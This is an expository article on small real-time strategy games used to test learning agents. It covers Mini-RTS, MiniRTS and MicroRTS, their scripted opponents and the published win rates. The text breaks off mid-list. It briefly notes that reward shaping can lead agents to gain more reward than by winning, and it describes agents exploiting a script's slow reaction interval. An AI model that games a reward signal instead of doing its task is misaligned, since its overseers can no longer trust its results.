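# Small real-time strategy games as testbeds for learning agents: fog of war, resource gathering and scripted opponents

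## Real-time strategy games and why researchers build small ones

A real-time strategy (RTS) game is a war game in which all players act at the same time. They gather resources from a map, spend them on buildings and units, and try to destroy each other. StarCraft, Warcraft and Age of Empires are famous commercial examples. Most RTS games also have fog of war, the rule that a player sees only the parts of the map near their own units or territory.

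Artificial intelligence researchers have used real-time strategy (RTS) games as test problems since the early 2000s. Much of the work on learning agents, programs that improve their play through trial and error and a numerical reward, uses miniature versions that run on modest hardware. There the agent usually plays against a scripted opponent, which follows hand-written rules and does not learn. Researchers usually report a win rate, the share of games that the agent wins. How informative that rate is depends on the rules of the game and on what the script does.

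### A short match

Two players, Red and Blue, start in opposite corners of a dark map, each with a base and five workers. The workers mine minerals, carry them back to base and return for more. Red spends its first minerals on a barracks, which takes a minute to build and then produces soldiers one at a time, each of which costs more minerals. Blue buys more workers instead. Neither player can see what the other is doing.

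Two minutes into the game, Blue sends a worker from the minerals across the map. Blue can see a small circle of ground around the worker as it walks, and near Red's corner it sees a barracks and three soldiers waiting for a fourth. Blue stops buying workers, quickly builds two barracks and has four soldiers ready just before Red's soldiers arrive. Red loses the fight and, with five workers against Blue's twelve, can't replace its losses. A few minutes later, Blue's larger army burns down Red's base.

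Players divide the skills in such a match into macromanagement (running the economy and the overall strategy) and micromanagement (controlling individual units in combat). Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues observe in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* that a good "macro" player usually has the larger army, while a good "micro" player keeps units alive for longer.

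Descriptions of the fog differ a little. The survey describes players as seeing whatever part of the map they have explored. *TorchCraft* (Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues, 2016), which describes a library for connecting learning programs to StarCraft, uses a stricter rule in which fog covers everything outside the current sight range of a player's units and buildings. Under that rule, Blue sees Red's barracks only while the scout is alive and nearby, and has to remember it afterwards.

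### Growth, defence or an early attack

Resource gathering turns timing into a strategic choice, and some invented prices make this easy to see. Suppose a worker costs 50 minerals and brings in one mineral per second, and a soldier also costs 50. Both players have 200 minerals to spend. Red buys four soldiers and attacks at once. Blue buys four workers, which together bring in four minerals per second. (Leave out training times, and the income from the workers both sides already had, since it is equal.)

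If Red's march takes 30 seconds, Blue has earned 120 minerals by then and can field two soldiers against Red's four. If it takes 100 seconds, Blue has earned 400 and can field eight. The two sides break even at 50 seconds. The same purchase therefore wins on a small map and loses on a large one, so researchers who shrink the map to save computing time can also change which strategy wins.

Blue could also have bought four soldiers and kept them at home. That would probably have stopped Red, because Blue's reinforcements have no distance to walk. But it would have been a waste against an opponent who bought only workers, because that opponent would have eight soldiers to Blue's four by second 100. An early attack, or rush, therefore beats unguarded growth, a standing defence beats a rush, and growth beats a standing defence. Synnaeve and colleagues call the trade-off between economy, technology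 and army the crux of strategy throughout the game. Buro and Furtak similarly warn in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research* that a player who puts too much into technology upgrades has too few units when an attack comes.

The right opening depends on the opponent's opening, which the fog hides, so Blue must scout to discover it. A worker that spends a minute walking around the enemy base gives up 60 minerals of income, more than the price of the worker, and may well die there. In return, Blue learns what to spend the next 200 minerals on.

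The value of scouting depends on how unsure Blue is about Red's plan. If Red opened the same way in every game, Blue would know the plan after a few games and could stop scouting. Buro and Furtak made a similar complaint about commercial games, whose scripts may challenge a beginner once but are soon easy to counter. A learning agent that plays many thousands of games against one script has far more opportunity to learn how to counter it.

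### What makes the genre hard for a program

Ontañón and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden information in real-time strategy games. The fog of war hides what the opponent has, and good scouting reduces that uncertainty. The opponent's intentions do not appear on the map, so the player can only build a sensible model of them.

Players in a real-time strategy game act simultaneously, and their actions take time to complete. Unlike in chess, the game continues while a player decides what to do. StarCraft runs at 24 frames per second, so a player has 42 milliseconds before the state changes. An order may take a minute to complete, so a player who orders a barracks has to guess what the game will look like when the barracks is finished. Most learning agents decide less often than the game allows. The number of game ticks (single steps of the simulation) between two decisions is called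 the frame skip.

The number of possible actions grows with the size of the army. Tian, Gong and colleagues (2017) give the standard example in *ELF*, a paper on a platform for small RTS games: 10 units with 5 choices each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions. An eleventh unit multiplies that by five. For StarCraft, Ontañón and colleagues assume 50 to 200 units with about ten sensible actions each, which gives between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ options per frame, compared with about 35 in a chess position. These numbers probably overstate the difficulty, since most of the joint actions are pointless or nearly equivalent, and professionals manage with 200 to 300 actions per minute. But the set of options also changes whenever a unit appears or dies, which is a problem for a standard neural network because it has a fixed number of outputs.

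Finally, the agent receives its reward only at the end of a game, which in StarCraft typically lasts about 25 minutes, or 36,000 frames. It learns whether it won or lost, but not which orders mattered. A common remedy is reward shaping, which gives extra reward for intermediate steps such as harvesting. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gym-μRTS* that an agent can then collect more reward by completing these steps than by winning.

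### The formal model

Game theory has a model that covers all of this except the shortage of thinking time: the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write it as

$$\langle I,\; S,\; b_0,\; \{A_i\},\; \{O_i\},\; P,\; \{R_i\} \rangle$$

In an RTS game the symbols have the following meanings.

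- $I$ is the set of players, here Red and Blue.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state holds everything true at one tick: the position and health of every unit, both stocks of minerals, each half-finished building.
- $b_0$ gives the probability of each starting state.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to player $i$. One action is a full set of orders for all of that player's units.
- $O_i$ is the set of observations that player $i$ can receive, which are views of the map with the fog on.
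- $P(s', \vec{o} \mid s, \vec{a})$ contains the rules. It is the probability that the joint action $\vec{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and gives the players the observations $\vec{o}$.
- $R_i(s, \vec{a})$ is player $i$'s reward, for instance +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

A policy is the rule a player uses to choose actions from what it has observed. In general, it has to use the whole history. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes it as $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is player $i$'s sequence of observations and actions so far. Some work, such as *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), uses simpler policies that look only at the current observation. That paper notes that an agent can carry an external memory if it needs one. An agent often needs one in a game with fog, because once the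 scout is dead, the current view contains no trace of Red's barracks.

Finding an exact solution is infeasible because a complete plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of plans grows doubly exponentially with the length of the game. With only two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Bernstein and colleagues tested their exact method on a toy problem of this size, in which two network nodes share a channel. With 2 gigabytes of memory, they could solve it for only four steps. More memory would not have helped much, since five steps already allow more than two billion plans for each player. Researchers therefore use learning algorithms that improve a policy from experience but don't guarantee finding the best one.

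If all the players share one reward function, the POSG becomes a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This model fits a squad of soldiers who each see only their own surroundings and all earn the same reward when the squad wins. An enemy with its own reward can't be a player in a Dec-POMDP, so researchers who use the model for combat have to treat the enemy as part of the environment.

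### A fixed opponent is part of the environment

The enemy goes into the rules of the game. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the step for a game without fog. Let $a$ be the agent's action and $b$ the opponent's, and let the opponent follow a fixed policy $\pi^B$. Averaging over the opponent's choices gives

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi^B(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

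and the rewards average in the same way. The opponent has disappeared from the left-hand side. If Red's script attacks an unguarded base 70% of the time, then for Blue an unguarded base simply has a 70% chance of coming under attack, much as a field has some chance of hail.

With fog the script acts on its own history $h^B$ and not on the full state. The repair is to make that history part of the state, $x = (s, h^B)$. The next $x'$ then records the opponent's action $b$ and its new observation $o^B$, and for the agent's own observation $o$

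$$P(x', o \mid x, a) = \pi^B(b \mid h^B)\, P(s', o, o^B \mid s, a, b)$$

This is a one-player POSG, or partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (2023) describes the same construction for any number of other agents with fixed policies. Solving the one-player problem gives a best response, the policy that does best against those particular opponents.

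When the opponents do not learn, single-agent algorithms suffice, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes. The guarantees behind those algorithms fail when the opponent is also learning, because the environment then changes as the agent learns. Self-play, in which the agent plays against itself or its earlier versions, has this problem.

An agent trained against a single scripted opponent learns only that one environment, and it can do badly when the opponent changes. He et al. showed this with a small soccer game on a 6-by-9 grid, where scoring a goal earns one point and conceding one loses a point. Their scripted opponent has an offensive mode and a defensive mode. An agent that trained only against the defensive mode averaged 0.504 points per game against it, the best score of any agent they tested there. Against the offensive mode, the same agent averaged −0.272,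 while an agent that had trained on that mode averaged 0.897. This weakness could not be seen from the score of 0.504 alone. Planning programs have a similar weakness. *Know your Enemy* (2023), on the bomb-laying game Pommerman, replaces the other players with fixed models so that the program can search as if it were alone, and the search becomes inaccurate when the real players behave differently.

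A partial remedy is to train against several scripts. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent plays each whole game against one policy, drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set. This is still a one-player problem, but the opponent's identity is now a hidden part of the state, as *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) proves in a more general setting. This restores an RTS player's reason to scout, provided the scripts call for different responses.

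Most scripted opponents are built-in AIs or competition bots. A built-in AI ships with the game, often at several difficulty levels. A competition bot is a program entered in a public contest, and it may follow a script, search ahead or have learned its play. Researchers tested agents against both kinds well before they applied deep learning to the genre. Huang and Ontañón (2019), in *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS*, mention a 2013 system by Jaidee and Muñoz-Avila that learned a separate policy for each class of unit and beat a built-in AI 80% of the time. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and there are no draws, an agent with win rate $w$ has an expected reward of $2w - 1$, so maximizing the win rate against a script is the same as solving the one-player problem.

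### Closed engines and large bills

Michael Buro of the University of Alberta called for research on RTS games in a poster at a 2003 conference, and he and Furtak published the full version a year later. They based their case on how badly the programs played. Commercial studios gave the computer player only about 15% of processor time and memory, because graphics sold games, and there was no contest to push programmers as there had been in chess. In *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, Buro and Churchill (2012) wrote that RTS games interested them because people handled the games' complexity better than machines did, and that complexity alone is no reason to study a game. The gap was wide in 2013, when Ontañón and colleagues placed the best StarCraft bots between D and D+ on a public ladder where average amateurs ranked between C+ and B.

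In practice, researchers could not connect their programs to commercial games, because studios did not publish their communication protocols or provide interfaces for outside software. The built-in AIs were also a poor guide to the state of the art. According to Buro and Furtak's *On the Development of a Free RTS Game Engine*, many beat novices only by seeing hidden units, acting faster or receiving extra income. Fog of war was unreliable too. In most commercial titles, each player's computer ran the whole simulation and hid part of it from view, so a player who tampered with the software could see everything.

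Buro responded by starting ORTS (Open Real-Time Strategy), a free engine, in 2001. Its server held the full game state and sent each player only what that player's units could see. Any program could connect and give orders to every unit on every tick. *AI System Designs for the First RTS-Game AI Competition*, by Buro, Bergsma and colleagues, describes the tournament that followed in June 2006. The ORTS contests ran until 2009, and annual StarCraft competitions replaced them from 2010.

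TorchCraft worked around the closed engine by injecting code into the running StarCraft program to send the game state to the learning program and pass its commands back. This let researchers use modern machine learning tools with a commercial game, but running many games was slow and awkward. Tian and colleagues complain that each copy of StarCraft needed its own software container. They list TorchCraft at about 2,000 frames per second with a frame skip of 50, which is some eighty times faster than a human game. Even at that speed, one copy would take about three weeks to play 100,000 games that each last 25 minutes at human speed. Open-source RTS games such as Spring and OpenRA were not much help, since their developers had focused on graphics and network play and did not intend the games to run faster than real time.

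Then DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned partly through self-play, beat professional players at the full game of StarCraft II. The obstacle was now the amount of computation needed to train such programs. Huang and colleagues report that AlphaStar's training used 3,072 cores of Google's TPU chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores for 44 days. The ordinary cores' share alone would take a single core about 6,000 years. Later attempts to reduce the computation still needed thousands of processors.

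Huang and colleagues list three ways around this problem, each of which changes what the agent has to learn. One is to isolate combat, as in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where two squads fight on a small map without gathering resources. The agent still has to learn micromanagement, but it no longer has to choose between growth, defence and early attack.

Researchers can also script the low-level actions, so that the agent orders a barracks and hand-written code picks the worker and the site. Huang and Ontañón wanted to avoid this. Their objection is fair, because part of the agent's apparent skill then belongs to the programmer. But the line between playing and scripting is blurry, because StarCraft II itself automates some actions for human players. When a player sends a worker to the minerals, the game finds the path and the worker keeps harvesting until it gets another order.

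Researchers can instead write a smaller game that keeps the economy, the armies and perhaps the fog, but has fewer kinds of unit and no graphics to slow it down. They disagree about how much of a real RTS game this preserves. Tian and colleagues class μRTS, also written MicroRTS, among engines with much simpler dynamics than a real RTS game, and rate their own Mini-RTS as more realistic. Huang and colleagues, one of whom created μRTS, maintain that it captures the core challenges. Both groups therefore have a stake in the question. A small game can also be combined with other shortcuts, as in Mini-RTS, where the agent chooses among a handful of scripted orders.

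## Mini-RTS and its two scripted opponents

Facebook's AI research lab released Mini-RTS in 2017 as part of ELF (Extensive, Lightweight and Flexible), a platform that runs many copies of a game at once and feeds them to a neural network. According to Facebook's *Introducing ELF*, the lab wrote the game to help test the platform. Tian and colleagues describe the agents they trained on it as the first to learn an RTS game with hidden information end to end, from the view of the map to the choice of orders, whereas earlier learning programs had mostly worked on separate battles. A reviewer of their paper doubted that RTS games would be the next Atari or Go, arguing that they lack Go's simplicity and have little practical use.

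### The engine

Mini-RTS advances in ticks. On each tick, players can send commands, and the engine carries them out and updates the game state. Units have a size and a position that is not tied to a grid, and they can collide. Most of their actions take many ticks. An average game lasts about 4,000 ticks.

The game has few parts. Each player has a base, which produces workers. Workers build barracks and gather minerals from deposits that hold 1,000 each. A barracks produces two kinds of soldier, which Tian and colleagues both call tanks. The melee attacker has many hit points and does heavy damage but has to get close. The ranged attacker is faster and shoots from a distance but dies easily.

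One laptop core runs the game at 40,000 ticks per second, partly because the engine draws no pictures and passes its data straight to the learning program. At that speed an average game takes a tenth of a second, so the core could play 100,000 games in under three hours, not counting the neural network's computing time. TorchCraft would take weeks to play as many StarCraft games, which are longer. In an example that Tian and colleagues published with the code, 12 processors played about 10,000 test games in 100 seconds. Training an agent took a day on six processors and one graphics card.

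### Nine orders and a partial view

Commands in Mini-RTS come in layers. A strategic order such as "attack" sends an attack command to every soldier. Each command lasts until that soldier's target is dead and issues immediate commands tick by tick. Researchers can let an agent work at any layer and leave the layers below to hand-written code.

Tian and colleagues put their agents at the top, with nine orders to choose from:

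- do nothing
- build a worker
- build a barracks
- build a melee attacker
- build a ranged attacker
- hit and run, in which ranged attackers move towards the enemy base, shoot, and back off if the enemy counterattacks
- attack the enemy base with all soldiers
- attack all enemies in sight
- defend the base and the minerals with all soldiers

Hand-written code carries out each order, and the engine cancels any that the player lacks the resources for. The agent can't command units individually, and none of the nine orders sends a worker out to explore, so the kind of scouting that saved Blue in the opening example is impossible. The agent can learn about the enemy's army only from what comes to its base or what its soldiers meet on the way to an attack.

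The agent sees the map as a 20-by-20 grid with several layers, which hold the type and health of the unit in each cell and the player's own stock of minerals. Fog of war limits the grid to what the agent's units can currently see. Tian and colleagues made one exception and told the agent where the enemy base is, so that it could attack. They mention no memory in the network, so the agent probably loses all information about an enemy soldier that moves out of sight.

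The scripted opponents play without fog. They see the whole map, including the number of tanks the agent has.

### SIMPLE and HIT_N_RUN

Tian and colleagues wrote two scripts for the game. SIMPLE does the following:

1. Build three workers and set them to gather minerals.
2. Build a barracks when there are enough minerals.
3. Build melee attackers.
4. When there are five, send all five to attack the enemy base.

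HIT_N_RUN starts with the same two steps and then harasses:

1. Build three workers and set them to gather minerals.
2. Build a barracks when there are enough minerals.
3. Build ranged attackers.
4. When there are two, send them towards the enemy base to shoot at troops in range, and hit and run if the enemy counterattacks.

Neither plan depends on what the other player builds. The scripts can see the whole map, which may help them find targets, but they don't use this information to change strategy. Their fixed plans also limit what the fog can hide from the agent. After a few thousand games against SIMPLE, an agent has had ample chance to learn that five melee attackers are coming, so only their timing and direction remain uncertain. Tian and colleagues varied both by placing bases and minerals at random and adding random units and buildings at the start. Without this, the games would have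 been nearly identical, because the engine is deterministic.

Tian and colleagues also had a human play the scripts. In 20 games, the human won 90% against SIMPLE and 50% against HIT_N_RUN, though such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. The researchers judged the scripts strong in combat but exploitable, and noted that SIMPLE is vulnerable to hit-and-run attacks.

### How the agents learned

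The training method was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). The network outputs a probability for each of the nine orders and an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward still to come from the current position $s$. When a series of decisions turns out better than $V$ predicted, training makes those decisions more likely.

The only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. The agent decided every 50 ticks, so an average game had 80 decisions and a single reward. A3C bridges the distance by looking $T$ decisions ahead and relying on its own estimate from there:

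$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t + \gamma^{T} V(s_T)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after decision $t$, $s_T$ is the position after $T$ decisions, and $\gamma$ (0.99 in the released code) makes later rewards count slightly less. Tian and colleagues mostly used $T = 6$. The sum is then zero except in the last few decisions of a game. Before that, the agent learns from its own guess, which is poor early in training. Larger values of $T$ gave higher win rates in their tests, and they recommend 20 in the instructions they later published with the code.

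Tian and colleagues also used a curriculum, a training schedule that starts with easier situations. A script played the agent's side for the first $k$ ticks, with $k$ drawn at random between 0 and 1,000, and then the agent took over. The agent therefore started with a working economy and in many different positions. They gradually withdrew this help during training, and the agents played the test games without it.

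### The scores

Tian and colleagues trained five agents for each setting and tested them in 10,000 games. Agents that trained and played against SIMPLE won 68.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between runs. Those that trained and played against HIT_N_RUN won 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Chance over 10,000 games would produce a standard deviation of only about half a point, so almost all the spread comes from training, where the same method produced agents of quite different strength.

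The abstract reports a win rate of "more than 70%", and Facebook's announcement also used 70%. Against SIMPLE, the median agent won 72.2% of games, but the average win rate did not exceed 70%. Against HIT_N_RUN, even the median was only 65.5%. These results are for the best of four network designs. The plainest design averaged 54.7% against SIMPLE and 57.0% against HIT_N_RUN, and two standard adjustments to the network (batch normalization and leaky ReLU) raised these averages by up to 14 points.

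The benefit of the curriculum is less certain than Tian and colleagues suggest. Without it, agents averaged 66.0% (± 2.4) against SIMPLE and 54.4% (± 15.9) against HIT_N_RUN. The HIT_N_RUN average was 9.2 points lower than with the curriculum, but the uncertainty of that difference is about 8 points, taking the uncertainty of each five-run average as its standard deviation divided by √5. The curriculum may well have helped, but five runs are too few to be sure.

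A player that picks among the nine orders at random won 24.2% of its games against SIMPLE and 25.9% against HIT_N_RUN. The hand-written orders explain much of this surprisingly good result, since even a random sequence of them will eventually build a barracks and some soldiers and send them to the right place. About 25% is therefore the baseline for judging the trained agents' scores.

Tian and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out possible moves in simulation and favours those that lead to more wins. Their version had access to the whole map and the exact rules, and played out 800 simulated games per decision. It won 73.2% (± 0.6) of games against SIMPLE and 62.7% (± 2.0) against HIT_N_RUN. It took two to three seconds per move, while the trained network took at most a millisecond.

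Tian and colleagues rightly warn that the two methods aren't directly comparable, so the results don't show that fog barely hurts a learning agent. The search judged positions by playing both sides at random, so it used no knowledge of the scripts' habits. The learning agents had trained against one script for a day, and could use what they had learned about it to make up for what they couldn't see. A less predictable opponent would have removed that advantage.

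### Winning through the opponent's slow reactions

In the main experiments the scripts, like the agents, acted only once every 50 ticks. The agents exploited this by sending two tanks to the enemy base. The defenders attacked one tank, and when it died, their attack command was complete, so they did not attack the other until the script's next decision. If a tank is equally likely to die at any tick, the survivor can fire unopposed for about 25 ticks on average, and 49 at most.

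Tian and colleagues then made the scripts decide more often, while the agents stayed at 50 ticks.

| Script decides every | Win rate against SIMPLE | Win rate against HIT_N_RUN |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ticks | 68.4% (± 4.3) | 63.6% (± 7.9) |
| 20 ticks | 61.4% (± 5.8) | 55.4% (± 4.7) |
| 10 ticks | 52.8% (± 2.4) | 51.1% (± 5.0) |

SIMPLE follows the same four steps in every row, yet the agents' win rate falls by almost 16 points. The two-tank trick may not explain the whole fall, because the experiment changes two things at once. A script that decides every 10 ticks leaves a gap of only about 5 ticks after a kill, but it also reacts five times as often as the agent in every other fight. Tian and colleagues add that agents could learn different strategies against faster opponents.

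Reaction speed also mattered in Capture the Flag, another small game on the same engine. The agents won 59.9% of games when they made a decision every 10 ticks and the script made one every 50. Tian and colleagues report only that performance was low when the speeds were equal.

Replays showed other behaviour that looks like good play. Agents rushed when they had an early advantage, blocked the path of invaders and attacked one enemy unit at a time. An agent with nine global orders can't choose which enemy a soldier shoots at, so some of this behaviour comes from the programmers' code.

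More recent benchmarks have tried to keep reaction speed out of the score. *RTSGameBench* (2026), which tests models that take in both images and text, pauses the game while the model computes its response, so slow models aren't penalized. This would not have closed the gap in Mini-RTS, because ELF also stopped each game until the network responded. The gap came from the fixed interval between decisions, which *RTSGameBench* also has. How often the opponent acts determines whether an agent can exploit that interval.

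### Training on one script and playing the other

In the paper's most informative experiment, Tian and colleagues had agents trained against one script play the other. They also took agents trained against a single script and trained them further against an equal mix of SIMPLE and HIT_N_RUN. Both sides made decisions every 50 ticks.

| Training opponent | Against SIMPLE | Against HIT_N_RUN | Against an even mixture |
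|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 68.4% (± 4.3) | 26.6% (± 7.6) | 47.5% (± 5.1) |
| HIT_N_RUN | 34.6% (± 13.1) | 63.6% (± 7.9) | 49.1% (± 10.5) |
| Both, no curriculum | 49.4% (± 10.0) | 46.0% (± 15.3) | 47.7% (± 11.0) |
| Both, with curriculum | 51.8% (± 10.6) | 54.7% (± 11.2) | 53.2% (± 8.5) |
| None (random orders) | 24.2% (± 3.9) | 25.9% (± 0.6) | not reported |

An agent that beats SIMPLE two times out of three wins only 26.6% of its games against HIT_N_RUN, about what random orders achieve. The map, the units, the nine orders and the opponent's first two steps are the same in both cases. The spread between runs is far too small to explain the 42-point drop. He et al. had found the same kind of failure in their small soccer game a year earlier, and it also occurs in Mini-RTS, a full game with an economy and fog.

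These agents may still have learned something of general use. Their average of 26.6% over five runs is uncertain by about 3.4 points, so the true figure could be above or below random play. An agent can also play in an orderly way and still lose three games out of four if it prepares for the wrong attack. SIMPLE attacks only once it has five melee units, whereas HIT_N_RUN sets out with two ranged ones, so an agent that has only met SIMPLE may never have needed an early defence. This explanation is plausible, but Tian and colleagues did not test it. The two-tank trick can't have been enough to win, since HIT_N_RUN reacted just as slowly as SIMPLE.

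The results in the other direction are less clear. Agents trained on HIT_N_RUN won 34.6% of their games against SIMPLE, about 10 points more than random play, but the standard deviation between runs was 13.1. Probably only some of the agents carried over useful skills.

Training on both scripts removed the collapse. The agents won 51.8% of games against SIMPLE and 54.7% against HIT_N_RUN, so their weaker result was 25 points above the weaker result of agents trained only on SIMPLE. However, they did worse against each script than agents trained on that script alone, by about 17 points for SIMPLE and about 9 points, with an uncertainty of about 6, for HIT_N_RUN. The average over both scripts shows little of the benefit, since it rose from 47.5% for the agents trained only on SIMPLE to 53.2%, a gain of 5.7 points with an uncertainty of more than 4.

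In principle, an agent that recognized its opponent early and then played like the matching specialist would win about 66% of games against the mixture. The actual agents fell 13 points short. They may have needed more training, or they may have been unable to tell the scripts apart in time, because they had no way to scout and apparently no memory of what they had seen. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

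Tian and colleagues conclude that diverse opponents are important for training agents with low exploitability, meaning agents that lose little even to the opponent best suited to beat them. Their table shows only that training on two scripts made agents decent against those two scripts. Nobody tested the agents trained on both scripts against an opponent they hadn't met in training, or searched for the opponent that would beat them most often.

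An agent can do badly on a test of that kind even after much broader training. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary learning agent in MicroRTS against a range of bots and its own earlier versions. It won at least 96% of its games against four weaker bots it had never met, but 55% and 1% against the two strongest. These figures come from a single training run.

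### The 2019 version: one model instructs, another acts

Two years later, Tian and Gong rebuilt the game with three other researchers for *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019), which studied whether an agent plays better if it first puts its plan into words. They needed a game that had more plans worth describing and that people could learn quickly.

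The new MiniRTS has six types of building and seven types of mobile unit. Peasants mine and build. Swordsmen beat spearmen, spearmen beat cavalry, and cavalry beat swordsmen. Dragons fly over water, and only archers and guard towers can attack them. Catapults demolish buildings. Most production buildings make only one type of unit, so a player who scouts a stable knows that cavalry is coming. But a workshop can produce archers, dragons or catapults, which allows bluffing, as Hu and colleagues point out.

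The agent in this version commands individual units and can send any of them anywhere on a random 32-by-32 map, so it can scout. It also has a simple memory. Its input distinguishes cells that are visible now, cells it has seen before and cells it has never seen. When an enemy unit goes out of sight, the input keeps the attributes the unit had when the agent last saw it. The model that makes the plans also receives a running average of the enemy units seen so far, by type.

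Hu and colleagues wrote six scripts to play against. (The new SIMPLE shares little more than its name with the old one.)

| Script | Plan |
|---|---|
| SIMPLE | Choose one type of army unit, train three, attack, and replace losses |
| MEDIUM | The same, with an army of three to seven |
| STRONG | Scout constantly with one peasant and train units that counter the army it sees |
| SECOND BASE | Build a second town hall and use the double income for a large army of one type |
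| TOWER RUSH | Find the enemy's town hall and build guard towers next to it |
| PEASANT RUSH | Keep producing peasants and send them to attack |

Pairs of people played against these scripts. One person, the instructor, wrote instructions such as "Build 3 dragons", and the other, the executor, carried them out with a mouse. Both saw the same part of the map. Hu and colleagues collected 5,392 games with 76,045 instructions. The opponent was a randomly chosen script with a random bonus or penalty to its mining income, and the players did not know in advance which opponent they would face.

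The human teams won 58.6% of the games. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of either side's strength, because the researchers gave stronger opponents to players who did well. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Wang and Wu reprocessed the released data and got 47.2%. They explain that the original processing code was not available.

Hu and colleagues then trained two neural networks to imitate the two roles, without using wins or losses as a training signal. At each step, the instructor network decides whether to issue a new instruction and, if so, picks one from a fixed list of the most common human instructions. The executor reads the last five instructions and chooses an action for every unit.

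The best pair, with a list of 500 instructions, won 57.9% of its games, lost 30.5% and drew the rest. With a list of only 50, it won 47.8%. Its opponent was a third network, rather than one of the six scripts, and imitated the human players' actions without using any instructions. When that network played against itself, each side won about 41% of games and 18% were draws, so the list of 500 instructions raised the win rate by about 17 percentage points.

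This is good evidence that planning in words helped an imitator of human play, but it doesn't show how well the networks would have done against the scripts. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, first assumed the scripts were the test opponents, then asked whether the networks had ever played them. Hu and colleagues say their networks learned scouting from the human games, but they report no measurement of it.

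Xu and colleagues had learning agents play against the scripted opponent MEDIUM, which in their version picks one of six army types at random in each game. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed completely, so they started with a network that imitated the human players and improved it through play. The improved agent won 57.5% of its games. In 2017, agents had learned from scratch in a day, but they played a simpler game and chose from nine ready-made orders.

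Xu and colleagues also trained an agent to follow written commands, alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation of the human games. On its own, the agent won 57.8% of its games. It won 92.6% when its commands came from a program with access to everything hidden by the fog and to the script's choice of army. For most army types, the program's commands were to build up to six peasants, then the right building, and then the units that counter the enemy's.

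That gain of 35 points is a rough estimate of how much the information hidden by the fog matters in this version of the game. It is probably too high, since the commands also included advice on the economy. The choice of army clearly matters a great deal, because the same agent won only 0.9% of its games when the commands were to build the units worst suited to fighting the enemy's. In the 2017 game, an agent trained on SIMPLE would have learned nothing new from a program that named the enemy's army.

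According to the supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent without commands did about as well against STRONG as against MEDIUM, even though STRONG scouts and adapts. Evidently, a script that reacts to its opponent is not always harder to beat than one that doesn't.

Later researchers have used MiniRTS mainly to study language. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) reuses the recorded instructions. *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a language model to instruct the agent which units to build against a script that fields two army types per game. Facebook Research archived the original ELF code in October 2023.

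## MicroRTS and its competition bots

Santiago Ontañón released MicroRTS in 2013, at first mainly for testing search methods. An agent has to direct each worker through every step of gathering resources, such as moving one cell north, harvesting, moving back and delivering the load, whereas an agent in the first Mini-RTS chose from nine ready-made orders. A contest held almost every year since 2017 has produced bots by many different programmers, so researchers can check how well an agent's win rate against one bot predicts its result against another.

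### The game

The map is a grid, and every unit, building and patch of resources fills one cell. There is a single kind of resource. Workers harvest it from a neighbouring cell and carry it to their base one piece at a time, and they can also build and fight. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce three kinds of soldier. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, a study on explaining the behaviour of learned agents, list these values:

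| Unit or building | Cost | Hit points | Damage per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ranged | 2 | 1 | 1, from up to 3 cells away |
| Barracks | 5 | 4 | none |
| Base | 10 | 10 | none |

Light units are the fastest and heavy units are slow. Leenders and colleagues call the heavy unit the most expensive, so its price seems to differ between versions of the rules. In *microPhantom*, Richoux (2020) cites simulated battles in which heavy units beat light ones, light units beat ranged ones, and ranged units beat heavy ones.

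A player wins by destroying everything the enemy owns, and the game is a draw if nobody does this before a time limit. Fog of war and random variation in attack damage are optional.

### The contest and its regular entrants

In the MicroRTS AI competition, every bot plays every other bot on a set of maps, and scores 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes the 2023 event, which had twelve maps, eight known in advance and four kept secret. Bots had 100 milliseconds per move and no graphics card. Unlike StarCraft bots, MicroRTS bots also get a simulator of the game from the organizers, so they can try out a plan before acting.

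On IEEE CoG's *MicroRTS Competition* page, the organizers of the 2025 event said they expected about ten entries and that the competition was aimed at students and others learning to program. A MicroRTS champion has therefore beaten a handful of rivals and the baseline bots that the organizers add.

Two of those baselines turn up in nearly every study. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning*, describe them as follows:

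- WorkerRush trains workers without pause. One gathers resources and all the others attack the nearest enemy.
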